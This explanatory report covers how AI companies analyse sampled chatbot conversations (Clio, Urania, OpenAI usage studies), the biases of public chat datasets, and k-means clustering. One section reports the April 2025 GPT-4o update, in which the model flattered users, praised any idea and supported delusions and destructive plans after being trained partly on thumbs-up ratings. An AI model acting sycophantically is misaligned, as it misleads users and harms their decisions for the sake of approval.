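# Privacy-Preserving Analysis of AI Chatbot Conversations as a Supplement to User Feedback

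## Why companies look beyond ratings and complaints

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini replies to a person's messages with text from a large language model, a statistical model that has learned from an enormous body of writing which words tend to follow others. The companies that run chatbots cannot easily tell how they behave in ordinary use because people send them so many messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day. Employees could read only a tiny fraction of these messages, and many users would object if they tried.

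Companies rely on user feedback, or passive metrics, which they can collect without looking into conversations. These include ratings, complaints, retention figures and A/B test results. Since 2024, several companies have also used conversation analysis, the automated study of a sample of real user conversations. It produces only aggregate patterns, such as the share of conversations in which users ask for help with programming.

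### What feedback needs from the user

A rating is usually a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and a complaint is a message to the company or a public post. A problem reaches the company this way only if the user notices it, cares about it and takes the trouble to report it, and some users stop at each of these steps. A student who copies a wrong date into an essay hasn't noticed the error. A programmer who spots a bug in the chatbot's code will often just type a correction and carry on. A user may well give a thumbs-up to lavish praise for a weak business plan.

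*Constraining Participation* (2024), a paper on the feedback features in chatbot interfaces, compares chatbots to infrastructure, which people tend to notice only when it breaks down. The paper argues for feedback channels that do more than collect simple preferences.

In some cases users have no reason to complain because the harm falls on someone else. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the company's system for analysing conversations with its chatbot Claude, describes a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines in September of that year. No single conversation broke the company's rules, and the spammers were presumably satisfied with the results.

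Companies can measure retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, without users reporting anything. The same is true of most measurements in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares them with users of the old one. But a user who returns because the chatbot is flattering raises retention as much as one who returns because it is useful. An A/B test can also only detect differences in the measures the company chose to record.

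Chatterji and colleagues found that 86% of ratings were thumbs-up in a sample of roughly 60,000 rated ChatGPT answers from June 2024 to June 2025. They included only answers after which the user sent another message, so the sample leaves out anyone who gave a thumbs-down and closed the window. They also don't report what share of answers users rate, so the 86% is weak evidence about the satisfaction of users who don't rate answers.

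### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, favourable feedback misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users whether or not they deserved it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's staff watched early usage for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

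OpenAI has published two accounts of what happened. The later and more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), shows that user ratings had entered the process twice.

Ratings first played a role during training. OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

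OpenAI also used ratings to test the updated model. Its A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, and on these measures the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The model had been trained partly on the same kind of thumbs-up clicks. If users reward agreement, training and testing err in the same direction, so the test cannot correct the training. It is hard to say how strong this effect was, because OpenAI published no figures from the A/B tests and also named the model's memory of earlier chats as a contributor in some cases.

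Before a launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". In this case, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but several said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but it had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it, and the evaluations it did have generally looked good. The company relied on those results over the staff's impressions and later called this "the wrong call".

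What OpenAI promised to change differs between the two accounts. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat dates to 29 April, puts the fault in too much attention to short-term feedback. The remedies there include giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, steering the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and letting more users test a model before release. Most of this still relies on feedback, only more of it and over a longer time. The account of 2 May goes further. OpenAI undertook to:

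- treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add evaluations for sycophancy to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes run an extra "alpha" phase for volunteers;
- improve its A/B tests, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

Neither list includes a regular analysis of what the model is doing in real conversations, although OpenAI was already capable of one. That same month, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) described running automated classifiers, without human review, over the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and a random control group. OpenAI wrote in its May account that its research on topics such as emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment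 process. It also said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier and which thumbs-up counts don't measure.

### Letting a model read a sample

Conversation analysis examines what people and the chatbot wrote to each other. The company samples conversations, typically between a few hundred thousand and a few million, and a language model labels or summarises each one. Software adds up the results, and analysts see totals and short descriptions of groups of conversations, never the chats themselves.

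The labels may come from a list that researchers wrote beforehand. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, had a model decide whether each message was likely to be part of paid work. Software can also derive the groups from the data. It turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Nearby summaries form a cluster, and a model gives the cluster a title. Clio works this way, and its analysts can find uses of the chatbot that nobody had thought to look for.

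Some questions call for an assessment, such as whether a conversation is harmful, whether an answer is correct or what mood the user is in. A language model that answers such a question is a model judge. Anthropic describes the process in its account of a recent research programme. A researcher writes a question, for instance about the kind of guidance a user wants, Claude answers it for each conversation in the sample, and the researcher receives the final categories with a percentage for each.

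Analyzing a random sample of conversations doesn't depend on users noticing a problem, caring about it and reporting it. Someone who never rates anything is as likely to be sampled as someone who rates every answer, though companies exclude some groups of users. Sampling can also measure how common particular uses are, such as the personal advice that surprised OpenAI. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, which would be about 50 million messages a day at the June 2025 volume.

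It is uncertain whether conversation analysis would have stopped the April update. A model judge checks only for what someone has thought to ask about, and OpenAI had not written an evaluation for sycophancy either. Clustering doesn't need a question written in advance, but it groups conversations mostly by subject, and flattery can occur in any subject. The method would have been most useful for following up on the testers' unease. Someone could have asked the model judge whether the assistant praised the user's idea without giving a reason, then compared the results for the old and new versions. That would have required someone willing to act on a hunch, which was also missing from the launch decision.

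Ratings are better evidence than transcripts of whether someone liked an answer. Chatterji and colleagues had human annotators and a model judge from 149 public chat messages whether users were satisfied. The annotators barely agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.20, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's kappa with the most common human answer was 0.14. The team also compared the model's judgments with real ratings and found that the model was about as likely to label a thumbs-down conversation good as bad.

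A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic acknowledges that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations.

Evaluating conversation analysis means asking both what it reveals that feedback does not and how it affects users' privacy. People typed those messages to get an answer from a chatbot, and most were probably not thinking of a research team. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that some users might find Clio invasive. Its safety staff can also trace a suspicious cluster to the individual accounts behind it, so not every use of the system is limited to aggregate data.

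### How the practice developed

Researchers first studied real chats in public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M appeared in 2023 and WildChat in 2024. WildChat contains conversations that users of a third-party chatbot, running on OpenAI's models, agreed to share for research. Anthropic objected that such datasets capture only specific contexts, and WildChat in particular leans towards casual and creative use. The datasets remain useful because people are allowed to read the conversations, which is why OpenAI's researchers used WildChat to check their classifiers against human judgement.

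Anthropic announced Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", on 12 December 2024. In the accompanying paper, *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied it to one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude. OpenAI's large usage study, by Chatterji and colleagues, followed on 15 September 2025. Its main sample has about 1.1 million conversations, with one message drawn from each. OpenAI's public announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives a figure of 1.5 million conversations, perhaps because OpenAI counted a second sample of 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users.

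On 24 August 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". It also reported the first use of the system by outsiders, in a pilot that spring. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May and received only aggregated results. Anthropic believes this was the first time external researchers had run public independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. It could review their work for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, but had no other control over the findings. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and expensive, and it has not yet decided how far to expand it.

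Clio protects privacy through instructions to leave out private details, minimum group sizes and automated checks, but none of these comes with a mathematical guarantee. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* presents Urania, a system that uses a stricter method called differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can change the published result.

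In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people had used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. Family photographs are among the most sensitive things people upload, and the researchers looked at no images or individual prompts. They write that the random noise that protects users also made it impossible to compare exactly how people worded their requests in different categories of use.

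## Which conversations are analysed, and which are left out

The results of conversation analysis depend on whose conversations are sampled. Researchers outside AI companies mostly work with public collections, whose contributors are an unusual group of users. The companies randomly sample their own traffic, which is closer to everyday use, but they leave out large parts of it.

### Free chatbots in exchange for data

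Two of the most widely used public collections come from websites that offered free access to chatbots and published visitors' conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations with 25 models, recorded on one such site between April and August 2023. Visitors didn't need to register, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed the researchers to publish their conversations. The data come from about 210,000 IP addresses, which give a rough count of users.

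Many of those visitors were testing the models. The site hosted Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the resulting conversations as short, with many edge cases and poorly defined tasks. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the collection in 2024, they also found many conversations that tested what the models could and would do. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, an open model that was the site's default, while only 7,304 are with GPT-4 and 2,241 with Claude 2. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted, and warned that the mix of topics might not match real use.

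WildChat's users were more often trying to get something done. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm. The first release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and similar details and scrambled the IP addresses, but acknowledged that the scrambled addresses and browser details could still be used to link one person's conversations. The latest version leaves out some users who asked for removal, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of the stories people ask chatbots to write.

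A free chatbot with no login appeals most to people who can't or don't want to open an account with OpenAI. That may be why 16% of WildChat's conversations come from Russia and 10% from China, compared with 22% from the United States. In a sample of English conversations, a classifier labelled 62% of opening messages as creative or assisted writing and only 7% as coding. At least one of two automated detectors flagged 10.5% of all user messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's detector flagged was sexual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset, but notes that its users are anonymous, so their demographics are unclear.

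The later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) gives its size as 3.2 million conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones. Much of what remains is not ordinary conversation. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that templates, defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations, account for 39% of the collection. The most common one, with about 200,000 copies, instructs the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for a video game. People had apparently connected the free chatbot to their own software. When the simulator study filtered out frequently repeated text, this removed about three quarters of the English conversations.

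Templates may also explain part of Clio's best-known finding about WildChat, the large number of requests for image-generation prompts. One template, which asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, makes up 4.55% of the larger release. Unlike most of the other common templates, it doesn't appear in a sudden burst after September 2024. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing chat collections, also showed a distinct group of Midjourney prompts in WildChat. The share of such requests may therefore reflect how often people pasted one text more than how many people wanted help with images.

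### Shared links and donated histories

Other collections consist of conversations that users published themselves. ShareGPT was a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. Vicuna's developers gathered these through the site's public interface to train their model, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. A commonly used version of the ShareGPT data has about 94,000 conversations, and 92% of its messages are in English.

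*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude from links that users had created with the chatbots' share buttons. Anyone can open these links, and people post them on X, Reddit and Discord. The researchers found the links by searching the Internet Archive, which saves copies of public web pages. They removed personal details and did not access anything behind a login. Still, the users had agreed only to make a link. Some presumably meant it for a few friends and would be surprised to find the conversation in a research dataset.

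A conversation enters such a collection only if someone thought it worth sharing and the Archive saved the link. ChatGPT conversations make up 72% of ShareChat, and the 946 Claude conversations make up less than 1%. Yan and colleagues can't tell how much of this imbalance comes from users' habits and how much from their own search method.

People seem to have been less guarded on WildChat, an anonymous site that recorded them, than in the ShareChat conversations, which they chose to show to others. OpenAI's detector flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as toxic and 2.9% in ShareChat. These figures don't support the ShareChat paper's argument that shared links avoid a weakness of WildChat, whose users knew that researchers were recording them and may have behaved better as a result.

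People who donate their chat histories give the clearest consent. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited people on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They requested their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data from a company. They then donated the histories after reading about the risks. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users by design. About 30% had a paid subscription.

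A larger panel comes from Measure Protocol, a company that pays volunteers for their data. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people in the United States, with more than 1.1 million prompts from July to October 2025. Most of these conversations presumably took place before anyone asked for them, so they record ordinary use. But people willing to sell their chat history probably have less to hide in it than others do.

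### How far the public collections are from ordinary use

Hicke and Tomlinson had access to a company's own chatbot conversations, which most researchers lack. They compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. To avoid most of the templates, they used only the part of WildChat from before September 2024. A language model labelled each conversation by subject and purpose.

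Even WildChat's least active users looked like enthusiasts. Creative writing made up 21.6% of their conversations, compared with 3.5% for the least active Copilot users. Programming made up 14.5%, compared with 5.1%, and travel 0.6%, compared with 3.2%. The researchers also compared the distributions of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from the least active Copilot users and 0.19 from the most active.

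Copilot's conversations are also skewed, toward search. Copilot was part of a search engine, and early in the study period 62% of its conversations were simple factual lookups. The comparison shows that WildChat poorly represents people who use a chatbot for search. It may better represent users of ChatGPT or Claude, which people also use for writing and programming.

Reweighting a public collection until its mix of topics matches that of the population of interest may not be a sufficient remedy, as *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) suggests. Suh and Chang took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven public datasets, deleted giveaways such as the placeholders that replace names, and trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the user's messages alone. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.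 It could even tell the two releases of WildChat apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They then compared three of the datasets in pairs, using subsets with the same proportions of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and message lengths. Accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing would again give 50%. So people in different collections write differently even when they ask for the same sorts of things. Such differences in phrasing would probably be acceptable in a study of how often users ask about cooking, but not in a study of frustration or politeness.

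### From WildChat to Claude

Anthropic ran into this difficulty in its 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Its own staff refine their questions over several weeks by running them repeatedly on Claude conversations. The outside groups could not do this because every batch of results needed a new privacy review, so they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the text of the conversations. Anthropic reports that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, and attributes this to WildChat's slant toward casual and creative conversations.

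The Stanford group tested its questions only lightly. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand for each question and compared their labels with those of a Claude model. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers reworded the questions until agreement reached 100%, then ran them on 10,000 more conversations to check that the answers spread across the categories. Perfect agreement on the ten conversations used to tune a question is weak evidence that it works on others, especially on Claude conversations, which nobody in the group could read.

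Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) records one outright failure, in which the company withheld all results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. Every group had a trial run on WildChat, but the Oxford group's presumably gave no clear warning of the problem. Testing the questions on a small set of Claude conversations from users who agreed to let researchers read them would be better, although it would again attract a particular kind of user.

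### What companies sample

Company studies avoid volunteer bias because users don't have to opt in. The companies decide which products, plans and dates to include, and the exclusions vary a good deal. The table includes *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT's business version.

| Study | Product | Sample | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, 2024 | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | 1 million conversations | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
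| Shao and colleagues, 2026 | Claude.ai, Free, Pro and Max plans | 249,834 conversations, 25 April to 9 May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
| METR's part of the pilot, described by Anthropic | Claude Code, Free, Pro and Max plans | About 250,000 conversations, April to May 2026 | Team, Enterprise and API customers; consumers who had not opted in to model improvement |
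| Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026 | Bing Copilot | 175,061 conversations, plus the full histories of 11,905 users, April to September 2024 | Interfaces in other languages than English; anyone active in the first three months of 2024 |
| Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise | 8.7 million classified messages from 973 organisations | Personal accounts, other plans and the API; organisations without industry or job-title data |

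Team and Enterprise are plans that employers buy for their staff. The API lets other companies build Claude or ChatGPT into their own software. Zero-retention customers have the provider's agreement not to keep their conversations. Anthropic said it left business customers out in 2024 because it wanted to study how individuals use Claude.

That choice limits what the later studies can show about work. Shao and colleagues draw conclusions about how "the workforce" deals with AI, but employees who use Claude through an employer's plan, such as staff at a bank or hospital with its own contract, can't appear in their data. They can observe only people who work on personal accounts, who probably include many freelancers, students and small-business owners.

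Claude Code is an agent, a program that can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as editing files and running tests. METR's Claude Code sample is even narrower, because it came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A programmer who works on an employer's confidential code has good reason to refuse. If such programmers also work on larger or older projects, leaving them out could make a study overestimate or underestimate how much time the agent saves.

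Exclusions can also come after sampling. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies. Anthropic says instead that it shared most of the results about misuse and altered or removed only those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. In the Stanford study, this affected groups covering 4.28% of conversations. Anthropic's account is probably more exact because it did the removing, and it means that most misuse is still in the published data.

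When a company samples conversations at random, a person who had a hundred of them is a hundred times as likely to appear as a person who had one. Hicke and Tomlinson found that frequent Copilot users turned more often to programming and professional writing and less often to travel and entertainment. A figure such as "10% of conversations" therefore gives more weight to heavy users' habits and doesn't mean 10% of people. For part of their study, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled people instead, taking about 250 users for each number of active days from one to fifty or more. But to include users' first conversations, they excluded everyone who had been active in the previous three months, which left out established users.

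### The parts nobody sees together

Business use has been studied more than Anthropic's exclusions suggest. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues classified ChatGPT Enterprise messages automatically, without any researcher reading individual messages. Their sample leaves out organisations that no longer had an active workspace six months after signing up. They also cite studies of Microsoft 365 Copilot (an assistant for office work), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and API records.

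Agents and software built on the API are still the hardest to observe. Nearly all the generated text in the Enterprise study came from ordinary chat, even though the product had begun to include Codex. Someone who talks to a shop's customer-service bot may be using Claude or GPT without knowing it, and none of the five samples in the table would include that conversation.

Each of those samples also covers only one company's products, and differences in method make them hard to compare. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares usage studies by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which cover about 1 million, 200,000 and 1 million conversations respectively. All three companies matched conversations to O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation, but Anthropic used Claude to do this, Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini. Anthropic sorted conversations into groups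 of specific tasks, while the other two used O*NET's broader work activities. If Claude's users seem to program more than Copilot's, some of the difference may therefore come from the labelling. Google's study of Gemini with Urania is even harder to compare because it covers only image creation and editing.

Users supplied the samples that cover more than one company's chatbots. ShareChat covers five services, but only includes conversations that people wanted others to see. The Measure Protocol panel covers two, with 2,626 paid volunteers from one country.

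## How clustering finds patterns nobody asked about

Clustering lets a company condense a sample of a million conversations into something a few analysts can understand, without starting from a list of categories. Clio is the easiest clustering system to study because Tamkin and colleagues published most of its prompts and settings in 2024. In August 2026, Anthropic described the current prompts as substantially the same.

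### From a conversation to a list of numbers

Clio starts from a random or filtered sample of conversations. Before the 2024 US election, for example, Anthropic had a model flag conversations related to American politics and ran Clio only on those.

Clio next extracts facets, which are answers to a set of questions about every conversation. Software computes some directly, such as the number of turns, and a model produces the rest. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, which identified the language of each conversation, for example, and rated how concerning it was from 1 to 5. Clio most often clusters conversations by the user's overall request. The model has to describe that request in English, in at most two sentences, and leave out names and other proper nouns as one of Clio's privacy measures.

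Tamkin and colleagues show what this does to several public conversations from WildChat. Four of them began as follows:

- One user wanted examples of things that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically.
- Another asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on new data.
- A third pasted in a quiz question about which grievance the American colonists did not have with England. The question was marked as worth one point.
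- A fourth asked how to make a father character with a mod, a player-made add-on, for the game Minecraft.

The summaries keep the subject of each request but lose some detail. The third records that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England, but it leaves out the point value. An analyst who wanted to know how often students give chatbots their graded tests would lose the best clue at this first step. The fourth names Minecraft, despite the instruction about proper nouns. In a fifth example, a user wanted a caption for a clip about video marketing, and the summary calls it digital marketing.

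Clio then uses a public model, all-mpnet-base-v2, to turn each summary into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. The summary about graphics processors should end up near other summaries about training language models and far from the one about metaphysics.

Clio embeds only the summary of each conversation, so anything the summary omits has no effect on which cluster the conversation joins. Someone has to choose the question that the summary answers, so clustering finds patterns nobody asked about only in a limited sense. Tamkin and colleagues point out that asking about the user's prompting style would group conversations differently than asking about the topic. Clustering by request would probably put conversations with flattering and critical answers to the same request in one cluster.

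### Grouping with k-means

Clio groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard method from the mid-twentieth century. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the software looks for the grouping that minimises this sum:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x_i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of summary $i$, $C_j$ is cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the centre of that cluster, the average of its embeddings. K-means divides the summaries into *k* clusters to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each embedding to the centre of its cluster.

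The usual procedure begins with *k* provisional centres. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the summaries assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result is often good but not necessarily the best possible, and it can depend on where the centres started.

In an invented example with two numbers per summary instead of 768, the metaphysics summary is at (1, 1), the quiz at (2, 1), the graphics processor at (8, 9) and the Minecraft mod at (9, 8). With *k* = 2, k-means would group the first two around a centre at (1.5, 1) and the last two around a centre at (8.5, 8.5). The squared distances from the summaries to their centres would add up to 1.5. Pairing metaphysics with the graphics processor and the quiz with Minecraft would give 105.5.

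With *k* = 4, every summary would be its own centre and the sum would be zero. Adding clusters can always make the sum smaller, so the sum can't be used to choose how many clusters to use. Clio's *k* depends on the sample size and can be many thousands. Anthropic doesn't publish the exact values, because people running a coordinated campaign could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without being noticed.

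Tamkin and colleagues also write that the types of conversation form a continuum rather than well-separated groups. K-means still divides this continuum into clusters, and many of the borders could have been drawn slightly differently. It also assigns every summary to a cluster, so a very unusual conversation is placed in the nearest one, whose name may not describe it. Clustering can reveal a use that many people share and nobody expected, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

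### Names, levels and the map

At this stage a cluster is a set of similar summaries with no name. To name it, Clio gave a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside it that were closest to its centre. The model had to write a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that fit the first set and distinguished it from the second. Without the contrasting summaries, neighbouring clusters might all get a name like "Help with machine learning".

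Clio then drops clusters that are too small or whose descriptions contain private information. Thousands of clusters can remain, so it arranges them in levels:

1. Clio embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and uses k-means to divide them into neighbourhoods of about 40, because the full list may be too long for the model to read at once.
2. Claude proposes broader names for each neighbourhood. It also sees the nearest clusters outside the neighbourhood, so that a theme on the border is neither missed nor counted twice.
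3. Claude merges duplicate names from different neighbourhoods.
4. Claude assigns each cluster to the broader name that fits best. The software shuffles the list of names each time, so that their order doesn't influence the choice.
5. Claude renames each broader cluster according to what it now contains.

Clio repeats these steps until few enough clusters are left at the top. It aims to shrink the number of clusters by the same factor each time. For example, if there are three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, the middle level has about 100.

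Tamkin and colleagues give the resulting clusters for the WildChat examples:

| Conversation | Base cluster | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics | Discuss deep philosophical and existential questions about reality and life | Explain and discuss philosophical concepts and existential questions | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
| Graphics processor | Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation | Implement and explain machine learning algorithms and models | Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields |
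| Colonists quiz | Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics | Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects | Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development |
| Minecraft mod | Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design | Assist with game development, design, and gameplay across platforms | Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design |

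The base clusters describe all four conversations well. At the top level, the metaphysics and programming questions share a cluster whose name would fit almost anything. The Minecraft conversation's cluster has the same name at the top level as at the base, so one top-level cluster can be much narrower than another. A question about tactics in a Roblox game fell under media content and entertainment at the top level, separate from the Minecraft question. Percentages for top-level clusters depend heavily on these grouping choices, and the lower levels are usually more informative.

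Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or a map. Clio draws the map with UMAP, a method that reduces each embedding from 768 numbers to two while keeping similar conversations close together. The map doesn't affect the clusters. Analysts can colour it by another facet, such as the language of the conversation or how often Claude refused, and zoom in on areas that stand out. In 2024 this turned up clusters that few people would have listed in advance, such as requests for Claude to be the Dungeon Master in a fantasy role-playing game.

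Outside researchers received less detail. For the Stanford study, Shao and colleagues got 891 clusters, including 185 kinds of request under nine broad headings. Each cluster came with its size, a description and figures showing how it overlapped with the answers to other questions. The researchers write that they could not study how a conversation developed.

### The accuracy tests of 2024

Tamkin and colleagues tested each stage by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% accurate. Half of the conversations were random, and safety software had flagged the other half as possibly harmful. They also checked 5,904 assignments to 183 base clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were slight, such as placing a request to analyse a company's stock in a cluster about business case studies.

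Another test used synthetic conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. They listed 20 topics, and Claude generated subtopics, opening messages and replies in 15 languages, producing 19,476 transcripts. Clio summarised and clustered these without seeing the list. The researchers then gave it the 20 topics and had it assign each cluster to one of them. It put 94% of the transcripts under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. It was 84% on a second set of transcripts about harmful subjects. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, and part to overlap between the topics.

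The 94% result suggests that summarising and clustering usually preserve a conversation's topic. But the researchers supplied the 20 topics, so it doesn't show that Clio would have come up with them itself. When they ran the process without the list, they judged the results by inspection and found them mostly sensible, though many conversations about geopolitics ended up in a cluster whose name combined complex topics with fixing technology problems. Real conversations are probably harder to sort than synthetic ones, since people change the subject, leave things unsaid and paste in text without explanation.

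Clustering was cheap even then. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 to cluster, including $45 for the summaries. They assumed that conversations averaged about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The estimate covers a single question. For each additional question that a model has to answer, it must read every conversation again, unless the software combines the questions.

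### Anthropic's cautions of August 2026

After the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic published the advice it had given them on reading clusters. The advice is much more cautious than the 2024 figures might suggest. Anthropic warned that cluster names are Claude's interpretations of conversations, not an objective measure of their contents.

Questions that demand an answer about every conversation can produce false findings. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong, Claude will find something wrong, even in a conversation where it behaved well. In an invented example from Anthropic, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running. Claude might conclude that a person who asked for book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. A study that asks for a problem in every conversation will overstate how often things go wrong and how badly. Anthropic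 recommends letting the model answer "n/a", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering.

An option like this can change a headline figure. Shao and colleagues sorted tasks by how much was at stake and reported that 56% were "consequential" or higher. They also found no actionable task in 34% of conversations. If the 56% excludes those conversations, as their phrase "assessable conversations" suggests, the share of all conversations is about 37%. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) nevertheless summarises the finding as "over half of Claude conversations".

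Numerical scales can force answers too. Shao and colleagues changed three of their scales from five points to six to discourage the model from defaulting to 3. They also measured how evenly the answers to each question spread across categories. The score is 0 when every conversation gets the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. A question about how users engaged with Claude's output scored 0.80. That score means the answers weren't nearly all in one category, but it doesn't show that they were right, since a model that picked categories at random would score close to 1.

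Cluster names also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic traces this partly to Clio's prompts, which it wrote with safety monitoring in mind. In Claude's instructions for building the upper levels of the hierarchy, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms, and the naming step can magnify this tendency. Ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy".

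This bias may be worthwhile for safety staff, who can read the flagged conversations and dismiss false alarms. Someone who sees only the cluster names can't do that, so for them a cluster called "uncritical sycophancy" is a reason to investigate further, not proof that Claude flatters people.

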